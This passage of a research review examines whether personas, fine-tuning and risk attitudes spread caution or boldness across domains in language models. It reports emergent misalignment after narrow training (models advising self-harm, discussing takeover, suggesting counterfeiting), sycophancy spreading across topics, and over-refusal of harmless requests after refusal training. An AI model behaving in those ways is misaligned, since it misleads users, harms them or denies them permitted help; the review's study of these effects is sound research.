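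So the format may still explain this number, though in a subtler way than by making answers unreadable. An error in running or recording the test is also possible. A count of how often Llama chose each letter would distinguish these explanations, but the paper doesn't include one. Without that count, the number is poor evidence that a persona can destroy a model's knowledge of a subject, and it is no evidence about caution.

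### The safety monitor

One of the 12 personas, the "Safety Monitor", was designed to be cautious. Its full description tells the model to look for potential harm in each request and to hold firm against dangerous ones. On JailbreakBench, a collection of prompts that try to get a model to ignore its safety training, this persona raised Qwen's refusal rate from 53.2% to 70.9%. The test had only 79 prompts, so refusals rose from 42 to 56. The label "You are a safety monitor." alone produced half of the gain.

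The starting figure of 53.2% comes from the paper's main table and is for Qwen with an empty system prompt. Qwen refused 44 of the 79 requests with its default prompt and, according to the table, 55 with the expert persona. The improvement is still substantial, and refusals also rose on two larger sets of harmful requests.

All three sets contain only harmful requests, however, so a model that refused everything would have scored 100%. The full persona also tells the model to avoid unnecessary refusals, but nobody checked whether it did. The results could mean that the model got better at recognising danger or just that it became quicker to refuse.

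The two distilled models refused almost no harmful requests, with or without the persona. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the models' training, which contained no safety examples and seems to have erased what the original models had learned about refusing, leaving no caution for a persona to bring out.

### Characters who refuse the wrong requests

In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) tested personas on both harmless and harmful requests from XSTest. Its 450 prompts contrast harmless questions like "How do I kill a python script?" with harmful ones like "How do I kill my neighbor?"

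The personas were eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat, the office manager Michael Scott and the computer HAL 9000. Seven models played each character in two kinds of conversation, both more than 100 rounds long. One was an interview about the character's life and opinions, and the other was a series of ordinary requests, such as for recipes and travel plans. The researchers cut each conversation off at ten points, from beginning to end, and asked the model the XSTest questions at each point. A second model judged whether each answer was a refusal, and it agreed with a human on 98% of a sample of 50.

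At the start, the personas made models more likely to answer harmful requests and to refuse harmless ones. Changing the threshold for refusal can't do both. For example, a model might refuse 90% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones without a persona, but 80% and 15% with one. (These rates are invented because the paper shows its refusal rates only as curves.) The model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, $d'$, would fall from 2.56 to 1.88, while its criterion, which measures its overall bias toward or against refusing, would barely move, from 0 to 0.10.

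As conversations about ordinary tasks went on, models refused more of the harmful requests and fewer of the harmless ones, so they regained some of their ability to tell the two apart. In the interviews, they refused more of both as time went on, which looks like a general shift towards refusing.

The recovery probably happened because the models gradually fell out of character. On ordinary tasks, they were noticeably less in character by about the seventh round, while in the interviews the decline became significant only near the end. By the last round, the number of word patterns that distinguished their answers from a plain model's had fallen by 41%. Few users will get that far, since these conversations were longer than 99.99% of those in WildChat, a large collection of real chats. The difference between using a persona and not using one was smaller in larger models, but still significant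 in Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Some of these refusals and answers have little to do with caution. When asked for Minnie Mouse's home address, a model playing the sarcastic teenager Juno replied that she wasn't some Disney character's personal assistant. Without a persona, the same model said that Minnie lives in a fictional world. A model playing Michael Scott, asked how to "snipe" a politician, started talking about exposing the man's lack of connection with the people. In both cases the model may just be imitating the character well, even though Juno's reply looks like excessive caution and Scott's like a lapse in safety.

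None of the eight characters was an expert, and several are villains. A physician persona might not make a model so unreliable.

### How much of this is caution?

If caution carried over from the persona's field to other tasks, the direction of the change would match the persona's profession. A general disturbance would appear with almost any persona, and its direction would depend on the model and the task.

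The experiment by Hu and colleagues allows a rough check of whether expert personas as a group change how often a model refuses. The average refusal rate over all 12 personas is available for each model, so removing the Safety Monitor gives an average for the other 11. Qwen refused 60.3% of harmful requests without a persona and 58.7% with one of those 11. The rates were 52.9% and 52.3% for Llama, and 85.5% and 85.1% for Mistral. Llama's refusal rate barely changed, even though much the same set of personas lowered its general knowledge score by 19 points on average. The averages could hide opposite changes, since the critic may well have refused more and the compliant assistant less. But they show no sign that expert roles as a group make a model more or less willing to refuse.

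In other studies, personas have both raised and lowered refusal rates. Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, asked 16 models to rate how offensive a text was, a harmless task, while speaking as a member of some social group. One older Qwen model never refused without a persona but refused 17% of the time with one, while several newer models hardly ever refused. Across the study, the choice of model and task affected refusals more than the persona did. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) replicated classic psychology experiments with language models, and each of two personas sharply reduced refusals compared with using no persona.

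Measuring refusals on both harmful and harmless tasks can reveal a shift in caution. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) reports that after researchers added a short biography of the user, sometimes mentioning a mental health condition, several models refused more of both the harmful and the harmless tasks, as a model with a lower threshold for refusing would. But the biography described the user, and the model had no persona.

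The evidence that personas disrupt a model's work is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they carry caution or aggression into other fields. Personas reduce accuracy and obedience to instructions even when they fit the task or contain nothing relevant to it, and the fictional characters mostly made models worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The Safety Monitor, the only persona in the grid designed to be cautious, did make models refuse more often, but it did so on harmful requests, which a safety monitor is meant to catch. When it wrote code or discussed philosophy, the researchers scored only the quality of its answers, so an answer with a needless warning would have looked the same as any other weak answer.

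## Does a model have one attitude to risk that it takes from the clinic to the trading desk?

Caution could spread between domains without any persona if a model applied a single attitude to risk to everything. In the earlier example, the right threshold was 5% for sending a patient to hospital and 50% for turning down a trade. A model with one fixed threshold of 20% would keep a patient with a 10% chance of needing emergency care at home and turn down a trade with a 30% chance of losing money. It would be too bold in the clinic and too timid at the trading desk, which are the two errors that Wang and colleagues describe in *FOCUS*.

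Two studies seem to disagree about whether a model's attitude to risk carries over from one domain to another. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, found that the models that took the most risk in triage also took the most risk when investing. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, changed how much risk models took in one game and found almost no change in another.

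### Three tasks and one measure of boldness

Sun and colleagues tested six commercial and open models, along with 100 people, on three tasks. In each task, each model rated the risk from 0 to 100 and made a decision.

| Task | What the model rates | What it decides | What counts as bold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | Danger of the route, after the flight | Each move across a grid with walls and a hidden wind | Moving forward rather than up or down |
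| Triage | Danger to a simulated patient whose vital signs keep changing | One of five levels of urgency | A less urgent level |
| Investment | Risk in the market, from 60 past prices | How to split money among three assets | A larger share in the most volatile asset |

The rating distinguishes a model that missed a danger from one that saw it and accepted it. Sun and colleagues put every decision on a scale from 1 (most cautious) to 5 (boldest). They then fitted a curve $E(x)$, the model's expected decision when it perceives a risk of $x$, where $x$ is the rating divided by 100. The model's attitude score for that task is the average height of the curve:

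$$\text{attitude} = \int_0^1 E(x)\,dx$$

Each model completed 100 trials of each task. Ranked from most cautious (1) to boldest (6), they came out like this:

| Model | Rank in both triage and investment | Rank with the drone |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 1 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4 | 3 |
| Qwen3-Max | 5 | 4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6 | 5 |

Kendall's rank correlation compares how two tasks order each pair of models. Six models make 15 pairs. Triage and investment ordered all 15 the same way, which gives a correlation of 1.00. Two random rankings have a 1 in 720 chance of matching that well. The drone task ordered ten pairs the same way as each of the other tasks and five the opposite way, which gives (10 − 5)/15, or 0.33. A correlation that low could easily be chance.

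All five disagreements involve Grok 4, which was the most cautious model in triage and investment but the boldest in the pilot role. It was also the least predictable in triage. At similar levels of perceived risk, it made its most common triage decision only 66% of the time, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so every time.

The drone measure may partly explain Grok's odd result. It counts moves up or down as corrections for the wind, but the wind in this task pushes the drone left or right, along its route. Moving up or down can take the drone around a wall but can't undo a push from the wind, so Grok's rank may reflect how it handles walls more than how bold it is. The measure can't be pure noise, though, because it put the other five models in the same order as triage and investment did.

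### What the rankings leave open

Models can rank in the same order in every domain even if each one changes its threshold between domains. Suppose one model refers patients above a 4% risk and refuses trades above a 40% risk, while another uses 6% and 60%. The second accepts more risk in both domains, but both sensibly accept less risk with patients than with trades. Sun and colleagues say that absolute thresholds varied between tasks. They plot the attitude scores without listing them, and we can't tell from the ranks whether any model took too much risk with patients or too little with money.

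The rankings could also come from some models giving higher ratings than others, a habit that has little to do with risk. A model that rates both an ordinary patient and an ordinary market at 70, and responds calmly to each, would look bold in both domains. Asking for the probability of a specific harm would reduce this problem, because researchers can check a probability against what happens.

The investment task has another weakness as a test of risk-taking. Sun and colleagues list only one average growth rate for the simulated market, so the most volatile asset offered little extra return for its risk. Putting more money into it might reflect a preference for risk, or just a failure to notice how small the extra return was.

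Compared with people, the models don't seem to differ much from one another. The 100 participants ranged from very cautious to very aggressive, while the six models fell in a narrow band near the human average. Sun and colleagues attribute this to training that pulls models towards a consensus, but they didn't test that explanation. Six results will also usually cover a smaller range than 100. The participants had at most 15 minutes for each task, so their scores were probably noisier, which would widen their range further.

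The study used a different persona for each task. The drone prompt told the model it was a precise drone pilot, and the investment prompt told it it was an investment analyst. The five consistent models therefore kept their order despite the change of role, but the study did not include a version without roles or test the drone pilot persona on the investment task.

### Changing what a model says and what it does

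Kocielnik and colleagues intervened inside four open models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, to steer them as they played two gambling games from psychology. In the Columbia Card Task, the model sees how many of 32 face-down cards are loss cards and how much it could win or lose, then says how many cards it would turn over. In the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, each pump adds money but may burst the balloon and wipe out the winnings, and the model says in advance how many times it would pump.

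The models also answered two questionnaires, one about general personality and one about their willingness to do risky things such as gambling. The researchers built steering vectors in nine ways and counted an effect only if it went in the intended direction and was well outside the range that random vectors produced.

| Source of the vector | Example | Changed the questionnaire answers | Changed the risk taken |
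|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of a personality or an attitude to risk | "seeks thrills and adventure" | 31 of 40 tests | 0 of 40 tests |
| Instructions for the game | "Flip as many cards as possible" | 24 of 32 tests | 11 of 16 tests |
| The model's own choices in the game | None, since the method uses no written description | Weakly and inconsistently | 16 of 16 tests |

The personality vectors, which are the closest to the persona vectors described earlier, made models describe themselves as risk-takers without making them take more risks. Even with steering at up to eight times the standard strength, their average effect on behaviour stayed within the random range. At higher strengths, three of the vectors meant to make models bolder made Qwen more cautious in the card game.

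The instruction vectors worked partly through their wording. The phrase "as many cards as possible", for example, favours large numbers, whatever the model's attitude to risk. When Kocielnik and colleagues subtracted twelve such cues, including quantities and the format of the answer, the vectors kept only 32% of their effect on behaviour.

The researchers built vectors from a model's own choices by comparing its activity in versions of a game where it would go far and versions where it would stop early. These vectors had by far the largest effect on behaviour, but only 7% of that effect carried over to the other game. With a vector from the balloon game, the odds of a bold answer in that game were about five times as high when steering towards risk as when steering away from it. In the card game, the odds were about 3% higher.

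This might mean that each game has its own control for boldness. But a model presumably turns more cards when the odds are good, so the vector may represent "these odds are good" rather than "bad odds are acceptable". It would then change the model's estimate of the risk, not its attitude to risk, and how it estimates the odds on a set of cards probably wouldn't affect how it handles a balloon. Asking the steered models to rate the risk, as Sun and colleagues did, would help to distinguish these explanations.

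Personas in prompts affected behaviour more than the zero out of 40 suggests. When Kocielnik and colleagues put the same descriptions in system prompts, the models typically shifted about 11 times as much as they did with steering at the standard strength. But behaviour accounted for only about 15% of the combined change in behaviour and in the models' answers about themselves, compared with 51% for game instructions.

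A questionnaire is therefore a poor test of whether a persona has changed a model's caution. The researchers could push a model's answers and its behaviour in opposite directions by combining a vector that changes the answers with one that changes the behaviour. This worked in 69% to 89% of attempts, depending on the model. Some of the steered models gave more cautious answers while taking more risk.

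### How both results can hold

Training could have made GPT-5.2 bolder than Claude Sonnet 4.5 in both triage and investment without creating a single setting that governs both. Similarly, a builder who likes cool houses might set every thermostat in a house low, so that all the rooms are colder than those in the house next door. Turning up the kitchen thermostat would still leave the bedroom cold.

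Sun and colleagues compared different models, so their result is about how models differ by default. Kocielnik and colleagues changed one model at a time, which is closer to activating a persona. If boldness barely spreads from a card game to a balloon game, it seems less likely to spread from a clinic to a trading desk, which have much less in common.

But the steering experiment doesn't rule out a shared control. It used small models, while most of Sun and colleagues' models are much larger, and the nine methods may have missed the relevant direction. Neither study changed one model's threshold in triage and then measured its investments.

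People show a similar gap between what they say about risk and what they do. Kocielnik and colleagues cite a large study in which people's answers about risk agreed across questionnaires, but their behaviour in one risky task was only weakly related to their answers or to their behaviour in another task. Sun and colleagues start from the view that a person who is cautious in one domain tends to be cautious in others, which fits what people say about themselves better than what they do in such tasks.

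### Safety training and timid investing

If models have a shared default attitude to risk, safety training is a plausible source of it. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, found that training models to be harmless, helpful and honest also made them invest less. The paper has circulated since 2024 and covers models from that period, many of them small, so the size of the effect may be quite different in current models.

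They fine-tuned five models on a general set of 178 examples, which includes declining to explain how to make a bomb. The effect was largest in Mistral-7B, which had had little safety training before:

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Its own rating of its willingness to take risks, from 0 to 10 | 6.28 | 4.05 |
| Dollars out of 10 that it put into a risky bet | 5.65 | 1.05 |
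| Money put into a stock market fund rather than a government bond, from 0 to 10 | 5.84 | 3.49 |

The risky bet has a 67% chance of losing the stake and a 33% chance of winning two and a half times the stake. Each dollar bet earns about 15 cents on average, so an investor who cared only about the average would bet all ten dollars. Across the five models, a 10% rise in the score on an ethics test reduced the appetite for risk by 2% to 8%.

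Ouyang and colleagues also report that this caution persists even when they tell the model to love risk. Under that instruction, the trained Mistral put only 3.92 out of 10 into the fund, while the original put in 7.23. But the trained model barely responded to any instruction. When they told it to avoid risk, it put in 3.61, almost the same as the original model's 3.56. It seems more likely that the trained model has stopped following instructions about risk than that it has a strong preference for safety.

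A version trained only to be harmless followed the instructions more closely than the original model did. In the risky bet, it staked $9.00 when told to love risk and $0.10 when told to avoid it, compared with the original's $8.16 and $1.78. Learning to avoid harm therefore doesn't always produce the stubborn caution. Training on all three qualities may have damaged Mistral more generally, since its score on a sentiment-recognition test fell from 70% to 17%, while the other four models' scores changed little.

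Excess caution also affected a more realistic task, in which Ouyang and colleagues had models read transcripts of companies' earnings calls and predict how much each company would invest. Light or moderate safety training sometimes improved the predictions, but heavier training made them too low. All the tasks were about risk or money, so the study can't show whether the same training made the models send more patients to hospital.

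A survey of 50 models in the same paper is consistent with a shared default. Models that described themselves as risk-loving generally took more risk in the investment tasks than self-described risk-averse models. Kocielnik and colleagues, by contrast, could change how a model described itself without changing its bets. Self-description may help predict which of two unmodified models will take more risk, but it is a much less reliable sign of whether an intervention has worked.

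### Personality prompts and risky choices

Personality prompts can change a model's risky choices, but not always in the same direction. In *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour*, Hartley, Hamill and colleagues (2025) asked models to name the smallest certain sum they would accept instead of a gamble. A 90% chance of $100 is worth $90 on average, so a model that names $90 is risk-neutral, and one that names less is risk-averse. Most of the models were risk-neutral by default.

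To measure departures from this, the researchers fitted a formula from prospect theory, a standard account of how people choose between gambles. In the formula, a gain of $x$ dollars has a value of $x^{\alpha}$. A model is risk-neutral if $\alpha$ is 1 and avoids risk if $\alpha$ is smaller. In the original research on people, the typical $\alpha$ was 0.88. Leaving aside the theory's other adjustments, a person with that $\alpha$ would swap an even chance of winning $100 for about $45.

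They then gave GPT-4o lists of adjectives for different levels of a trait. An earlier version of *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* reports that higher openness, the trait of liking new ideas and experiences, went with a larger $\alpha$ (a correlation of 0.63). But the prompts never made GPT-4o seek risk when it stood to gain. In the older GPT-4-Turbo, more openness went with less risk-taking. The published version adds that smaller models trained to imitate the advanced ones showed no such effect. The same personality can push different models in different directions, as the "bold" and "cautious" physician personas did in triage.

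Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *More Than Just Style*, compared prompts with fine-tuning. They trained versions of four small models to favour either "Thinking", which stresses logic, or "Feeling", which stresses empathy and personal values. Neither description mentions risk, but in three of the four models, the Thinking version chose the less variable of two lotteries more often than the Feeling version did.

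The researchers also gave each trained model a prompt for the opposite personality. In 73.9% of 138 comparisons, the model's behaviour still differed from the original model's in the direction of its training. For individual decisions, which included the risky choices, the figure was 68.8%.

This definition of persistence is generous, because even a tiny remaining difference counts. In one task, Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, chose between two machines with uncertain rewards, one of which had a shorter record of past results. The original model chose the less familiar machine 74.3% of the time, and Feeling training cut this to 31.3%. Adding a Thinking prompt brought it back up to 66.3%. Liu and colleagues count the effect of the training as persistent, although the prompt removed about four fifths of it.

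In the lottery choices, the prompt had a larger effect than the training. The original model chose the more variable lottery 54.5% of the time, and the Feeling version chose it 69.7% of the time. A Thinking prompt lowered the Feeling version's rate to 24.4%.

Some of these choices may reflect the model's arithmetic as much as its attitude to risk. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues added each option's average payoff to the question, though the model could have calculated it from the numbers already there. In Llama 3.1 8B, this changed half of the Feeling version's choices and 82.5% of the Thinking version's. The addition would have changed few choices if the model had a settled attitude to risk and already weighed the odds well.

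The results for Llama 3.2 3B also count against a single scale from cautious to bold. Feeling training made the model more willing to choose a variable lottery but less willing to choose an unfamiliar machine. Only the lotteries come with stated odds, so the model may have become more willing to take known risks and less willing to take unknown ones. Triage and trading both involve a mix of the two, so a persona that changed a model this way could make it bolder with one patient and more cautious with the next.

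## Does behaviour learned by training in one domain spread to others?

Bad behaviour learned in one domain can spread to others. In 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned models to write computer code with security flaws, and the models began to misbehave in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In the same year, Turner, Soligo and colleagues built training sets from bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement to take up dangerous sports. According to *Activation Oracles* (2025), models trained on these sets may recommend self-harm or talk about taking over the world in response to unrelated questions. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a version of GPT-4o, trained on incorrect advice about cars, that suggested counterfeiting to a user who needed money quickly.

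The effect depends on the content of the answers as well as the narrowness of the subject. GPT-4o did not become misaligned after training on good advice in the same domains, and subtly wrong advice had slightly more effect than obviously wrong advice. The training data also affects the type of misbehaviour. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on incorrect advice tend to recommend harmful things. Researchers still disagree about why narrow training has such broad effects, but some explanations involve directions in the model's internal activity that many kinds of bad behaviour share.

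Ordinary conversation in the training data seems to limit the spread. For *Activation Oracles*, researchers trained two models on each of Turner and colleagues' three kinds of bad advice, mixed with an equal number of ordinary chat examples. Only one of the six models became significantly misaligned. It was trained on risky financial advice, and 18% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned.

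### A straight line between two domains

Mukherjee and colleagues measured how the amount of bad behaviour inside the training domain relates to the amount outside it. They fine-tuned five models from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Falcon families, each with 7 to 14 billion parameters, to adopt one of two personas.

For the unsafe persona, the researchers trained models on either medical advice or extreme sports. One training answer told a heavy methamphetamine user that withdrawal is often mild and needs no professional help. Another told a new skateboarder to start by jumping down flights of stairs without protective gear. They then tested each model on the other subject and on cooking, cybersecurity, home repair and social advice.

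The sycophantic persona agreed with whatever the user believed. Its training questions were legal or medical, and the test also covered finance, security and sports. In one training example, a user believes the right response to a competitor's legal threat is to send the competitor all of the company's confidential information, and the model enthusiastically agrees.

A judge model labelled each answer as showing the persona or not. The researchers varied the learning rate, the amount of data and other settings, producing models that showed the persona in anywhere from almost none to almost all of their in-domain answers.

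They then converted these rates with the probit function, which is the same as the $z$ in the formulas for skill and criterion. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. On this scale, the results for each pair of domains fell close to a straight line:

$$\text{probit}(p_{\text{out}}) \approx a + b \times \text{probit}(p_{\text{in}})$$

$p_{\text{in}}$ is the share of answers in the training domain that show the persona, and $p_{\text{out}}$ is the share in another domain. The slope $b$ is how fast the behaviour grows outside the training domain as it grows inside, and $a$ is the intercept.

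When the researchers trained all the layers, the line accounted for at least 90% of the variation in each of the 14 domain pairs they plotted together. For training on medicine and testing on home repair, it accounted for 97%. Models from different families mostly fell on the same line, even though their rates of unsafe advice differed a lot.

A shifted threshold could produce a line like this. If training made a model tolerate more danger in its medical advice, and its tolerance in home repair rose 0.63 times as much, the results would lie on a line with a slope of 0.63. But a model that gradually lost its knowledge of what is dangerous might produce a similar line, so the line doesn't prove that the threshold shifted.

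### Training only the last layers

The slope depends on which layers the training changes. Mukherjee and colleagues repeated the experiment but trained only three consecutive layers. From medicine to home repair, the slope was 0.63 when they trained the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained the last three.

Suppose that a model gives unsafe answers to 90% of medical questions. The probit of 90% is 1.28. With an invented height of −0.5 for both lines, early-layer training gives 0.63 × 1.28 − 0.5 = 0.31, which converts back to 62% unsafe answers about home repair. Late-layer training gives 0.37 × 1.28 − 0.5 = −0.03, or 49%. The same lines give these results at other rates:

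| Unsafe medical answers | Unsafe home-repair answers after early-layer training | Unsafe home-repair answers after late-layer training |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 17% |
| 50% | 31% | 31% |
| 90% | 62% | 49% |

A shallower slope therefore doesn't guarantee less spread. In this example, late-layer training does worse when the persona is weak and better only when it is strong. The outcome also depends on the heights of the two lines, which may differ.

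To check this directly, the researchers paired early-layer and late-layer models that gave unsafe in-domain answers at nearly the same rate. Across all pairs, late-layer training lowered the out-of-domain rate by a median of only 2 percentage points. But where both models gave unsafe answers to at least half of the in-domain questions, the median reduction was 28 points, and the late-layer model had the lower out-of-domain rate in 94% of comparisons. Late-layer training therefore limits the spread of a strongly learned persona fairly well but makes little difference to a weak one.

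Ordinary regularisation, which restricts how much training can change a model, did not have this effect. In the larger Qwen model, neither weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero during training, nor the size of the LoRA adapters changed the slope by more than 0.13 in any domain. Training only the last layers lowered the slope by a median of 0.28 compared with training the whole model. Regularisation can reduce unsafe advice about home repair, but mostly by making the model learn less of the persona in medicine too.

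Late-layer training may also limit how far useful learning spreads. Mukherjee and colleagues trained the larger Qwen model to answer questions about Wikipedia passages, then tested it on other kinds of text and in other languages. The slope was again lower when they trained later layers. A hospital that used this method to confine a persona might also confine some useful skills.

### Flattery, and models outside the sample

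Sycophancy spread almost completely. In every pair of domains, the two rates were close to equal, so a model that flattered users in 90% of its legal answers would do so in about 90% of its financial ones. Training only the last layers made no real difference.

The researchers suggest that sycophancy generalises more easily than unsafe advice. The form of the questions may also contribute to the difference. In both of the published training examples, a user gives a name and then states a mistaken belief. If the test questions share that pattern, a model could learn to agree whenever the pattern appears, largely regardless of the subject.

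The lines are less reliable for a model that was not used to fit them. The researchers left out one model at a time, fitted the line to the other four and predicted that model's results. The predictions typically accounted for 94% of the variation in sycophancy and 67% in unsafe advice. In 7 of the 50 tests on unsafe advice, the predictions were worse than guessing the left-out model's average every time.

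OLMo's slope from extreme sports to medicine was only 0.16, while the other four models had slopes between 0.39 and 0.66. A developer with a new model would therefore need to measure its behaviour in the other domain at least a few times before relying on a published line.

### Unsafe advice and boldness

In medicine, the unsafe persona behaves much like a model with a high decision threshold. The judge is instructed to mark an answer as unsafe if it plays down warning signs, tells the user to delay care or leaves out a necessary caution, which are the mistakes a model makes when it under-triages.

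However, the judge had no label for too much caution. A model that sent every patient to the emergency department could have scored as perfectly safe, so the scores don't show whether a model's threshold for sending patients there was better or just lower. They also don't show whether an unsafe model missed the danger or recognised and accepted it.

Outside medicine, "unsafe" covers more than boldness. It includes social advice that recommends lying, manipulation or revenge, and cooking advice that adds cleaning chemicals to food. A trader who accepts large risks has no particular reason to do any of this, so the persona that spread in these experiments resembles a generally bad adviser more than a bold one.

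The share of answers that count as unsafe also depends heavily on the judge's instructions. Mukherjee and colleagues judged 547,156 answers and found that 25.4% were unsafe under their own instructions, but only 4.3% of the same answers were under Betley and colleagues' stricter definition of misalignment. The relationship between domains was much the same under both, which makes it more trustworthy than any single rate. The difference between early and late layers was also much the same.

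Turner and colleagues' training set of risky financial advice is the closest match in this research to the aggressive trading persona that worries Wang and colleagues in *FOCUS*. But its advice is bad even by the standards of finance, whereas a developer building a trading assistant would train it on risks worth taking. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, training on good advice did not cause misalignment, although a test for misalignment might well miss a modest change in how readily a model sends patients to hospital.

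### Refusals that spread beyond their subject

The spread of unsafe behaviour is far better documented than the spread of caution. Mukherjee and colleagues did not train a cautious persona, and much of the evidence about caution concerns only one form of it, refusing to answer.

In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest case. They tried to teach a model one narrow refusal: it should decline to write political propaganda and targeted persuasion but still answer factual questions about politics. They gave the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 about 40,000 requests for such material with an instruction to refuse, and retried with stronger instructions when it didn't. They then fine-tuned the model to give the same refusals without the instruction.

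After this training, the model refused 84.75% of the political requests, up from 9.47%. It also refused 74% of the 250 harmless questions in XSTest, up from 2%, even though that test has nothing to do with political persuasion.

Most of this seems to come from a much lower threshold for refusing, though the model also became somewhat worse at judging what to refuse. On three general collections of harmful requests, the share of unsafe responses fell from 26.26% to 0.14%. If every safe response counts as a refusal, the model's criterion for refusing dropped from about 0.7 to −1.8, while its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones fell from about 2.7 to 2.3. These estimates are rough, because a response can be safe without being a refusal.

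The 74% comes from an extreme version of the training, which used only refusals. When harmless questions and answers were mixed in, the model refused far fewer of the harmless XSTest questions. It refused 15.2% when the answers came from an outside source and 5.2% when it had written them itself.

López-Ávila and colleagues also wrote pairs of political requests on the same topic, one that should be refused and one that should be answered. Adding pairs to the training cut refusals of new harmless requests of this kind from 32.94% to 4.16%, while refusals of harmful ones fell from 91.88% to 87.72%. $d'$ rose from about 1.8 to 2.9, so the pairs seem to have made the model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, as well as less quick to refuse.

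### A word can carry caution

Refusals can also spread to harmless questions that contain a risky-looking word. Kim and Kim (2026) found in *Refuse without Refusal* that this is partly due to the stock apology at the start of a typical refusal.

Four models were trained on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 refusals. Most versions of the refusals differed only in form, such as whether they included an apology, reasons for refusing, or both. After training on refusals with an apology followed by reasons, Llama 3.1 8B would not explain how to blow up a balloon, and it gave a proper answer to only 39% of the harmless XSTest questions.

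| Form of the refusals in training | Harmless XSTest questions answered |
|---|---|
| Apology, then reasons | 39% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reasons | 44% |
| One of 15 varied refusal statements, then reasons | 55% |
| Reasons only | 71% |
| Reasons only, naming the specific request | 80% |

Without the apology, the model still obeyed only 2% to 6% of the requests in two sets of harmful requests, compared with 2% with it. It had become better at telling the two kinds of question apart. Even a friendly opening did damage, so part of the problem is starting every safety answer with the same words. Kim and Kim think this repetition makes a model more likely to link the opening to superficial features of the question.

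To test the idea, they added the apology only to training answers whose question contained a chosen word. When the word was "shoot", the model answered 72% of harmless questions containing it, such as questions about photography, compared with 88% when no training answer had an apology. When they chose a different word, the model still answered 88% to 90% of the "shoot" questions.

Questions about money fit the pattern less well. The model answered 60% of them when no training answer had an apology, 36% when the chosen word was "money", and 42% when it was "drug", "kill", "steal" or "shoot". Some of the extra caution therefore spread to questions about money even when "money" was not the chosen word. With 50 questions for each word, the drop from 60% to 42% is a difference of nine questions, so it should be tested on a larger set.

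A medical model could become overcautious about finance without having learned to be cautious in general. If its training linked refusals to the word "drug", it might respond too cautiously to a question about shares in a drug company. Asking the same question about a shipping company would help to show whether the word "drug" or the subject of finance caused the caution.

More generally, how far a trained behaviour spreads may depend on how similar the questions are. In the experiments of *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), safety training pushed refusals of harmless but toxic-looking prompts above 20%. For part of training, a small Qwen model also had about a 10% chance of refusing entirely normal prompts. The suggested explanation is that training a model to refuse one question also affects its responses to questions it processes similarly. But *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned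 Large Language Models* (2026) argues that existing methods offer little understanding of why models refuse harmless questions even after training on correctly labelled examples.

### Teaching a model to dislike risk

Models can be cautious in ways other than refusing requests. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) directly trained models to be risk-averse. They hope that a risk-averse AI with bad goals would accept a modest payment for cooperating rather than gamble on a rebellion.

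The researchers wrote descriptions of a character who is risk-averse about money, computing power and other resources. A copy of the model with the description in its prompt served as the teacher, and another copy learned to respond the same way without the description. They used two Gemma models and two Qwen models.

The descriptions specified the degree of risk aversion with a formula for the value of $x$ dollars, $u(x) = -e^{-0.01x}$. Under this formula, a coin flip for $100 is worth about as much as a guaranteed $38, although its average payoff is $50. The character should therefore take a guaranteed $40 over the coin flip. But it should choose a 75% chance of $600 over a guaranteed $5, because refusing every gamble would be too cautious.

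The Gemma models learned the attitude well. It carried over strongly to choices about hours of computing time, but more weakly to choices about lives saved or money for another user. The Qwen models learned less from the training, although all four followed the description readily when it was in the prompt.

The training situations came from 16 domains, including personal finance, charity and the allocation of computing power, and the character description mentioned computing power by name, so this does not test spread from one narrow domain. The weaker effect on lives is more informative. Even training designed to create a broad disposition had less influence when the stakes changed from the model's own resources to human lives, a change roughly comparable to moving from financial trading to medical care. However, the description concerned resources under the model's control, and a model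 could reasonably treat lives differently.

The larger Gemma model also overshot the intended attitude and was too cautious every time on gambles close to the point where the character should be indifferent. All four models became more inclined towards immediate rewards, which Dhoot and colleagues had not set out to teach.

### A change of tone

Training that never mentions risk can still change how often a model refuses. For *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) fine-tuned five models on 1,617 ordinary conversations in which GPT-4o had rewritten the answers in a warmer tone while keeping the facts the same. They also trained cold versions of two of the models on terse, unemotional answers.

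They then asked each version medical exam questions, reworded as if the user were describing a relative. The number of refusals out of 14,000 answers changed dramatically in some models:

| Model | Original | Warm | Cold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-70B | 633 | 50 | 710 |
| Llama-8B | 708 | 56 | Not trained |
| GPT-4o | 40 | 35 | Not trained |
| Mistral-Small | 60 | 91 | Not trained |
| Qwen-32B | 32 | 64 | 20 |

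Warmth made the Llama models far less likely to refuse, but made Mistral-Small and Qwen-32B more likely to. Its effect also varied within Llama-70B, where refusals of medical questions fell by 92% while refusals of trivia questions rose from 18 to 80. If warmth had simply raised or lowered a general level of caution, both would have moved in the same direction.

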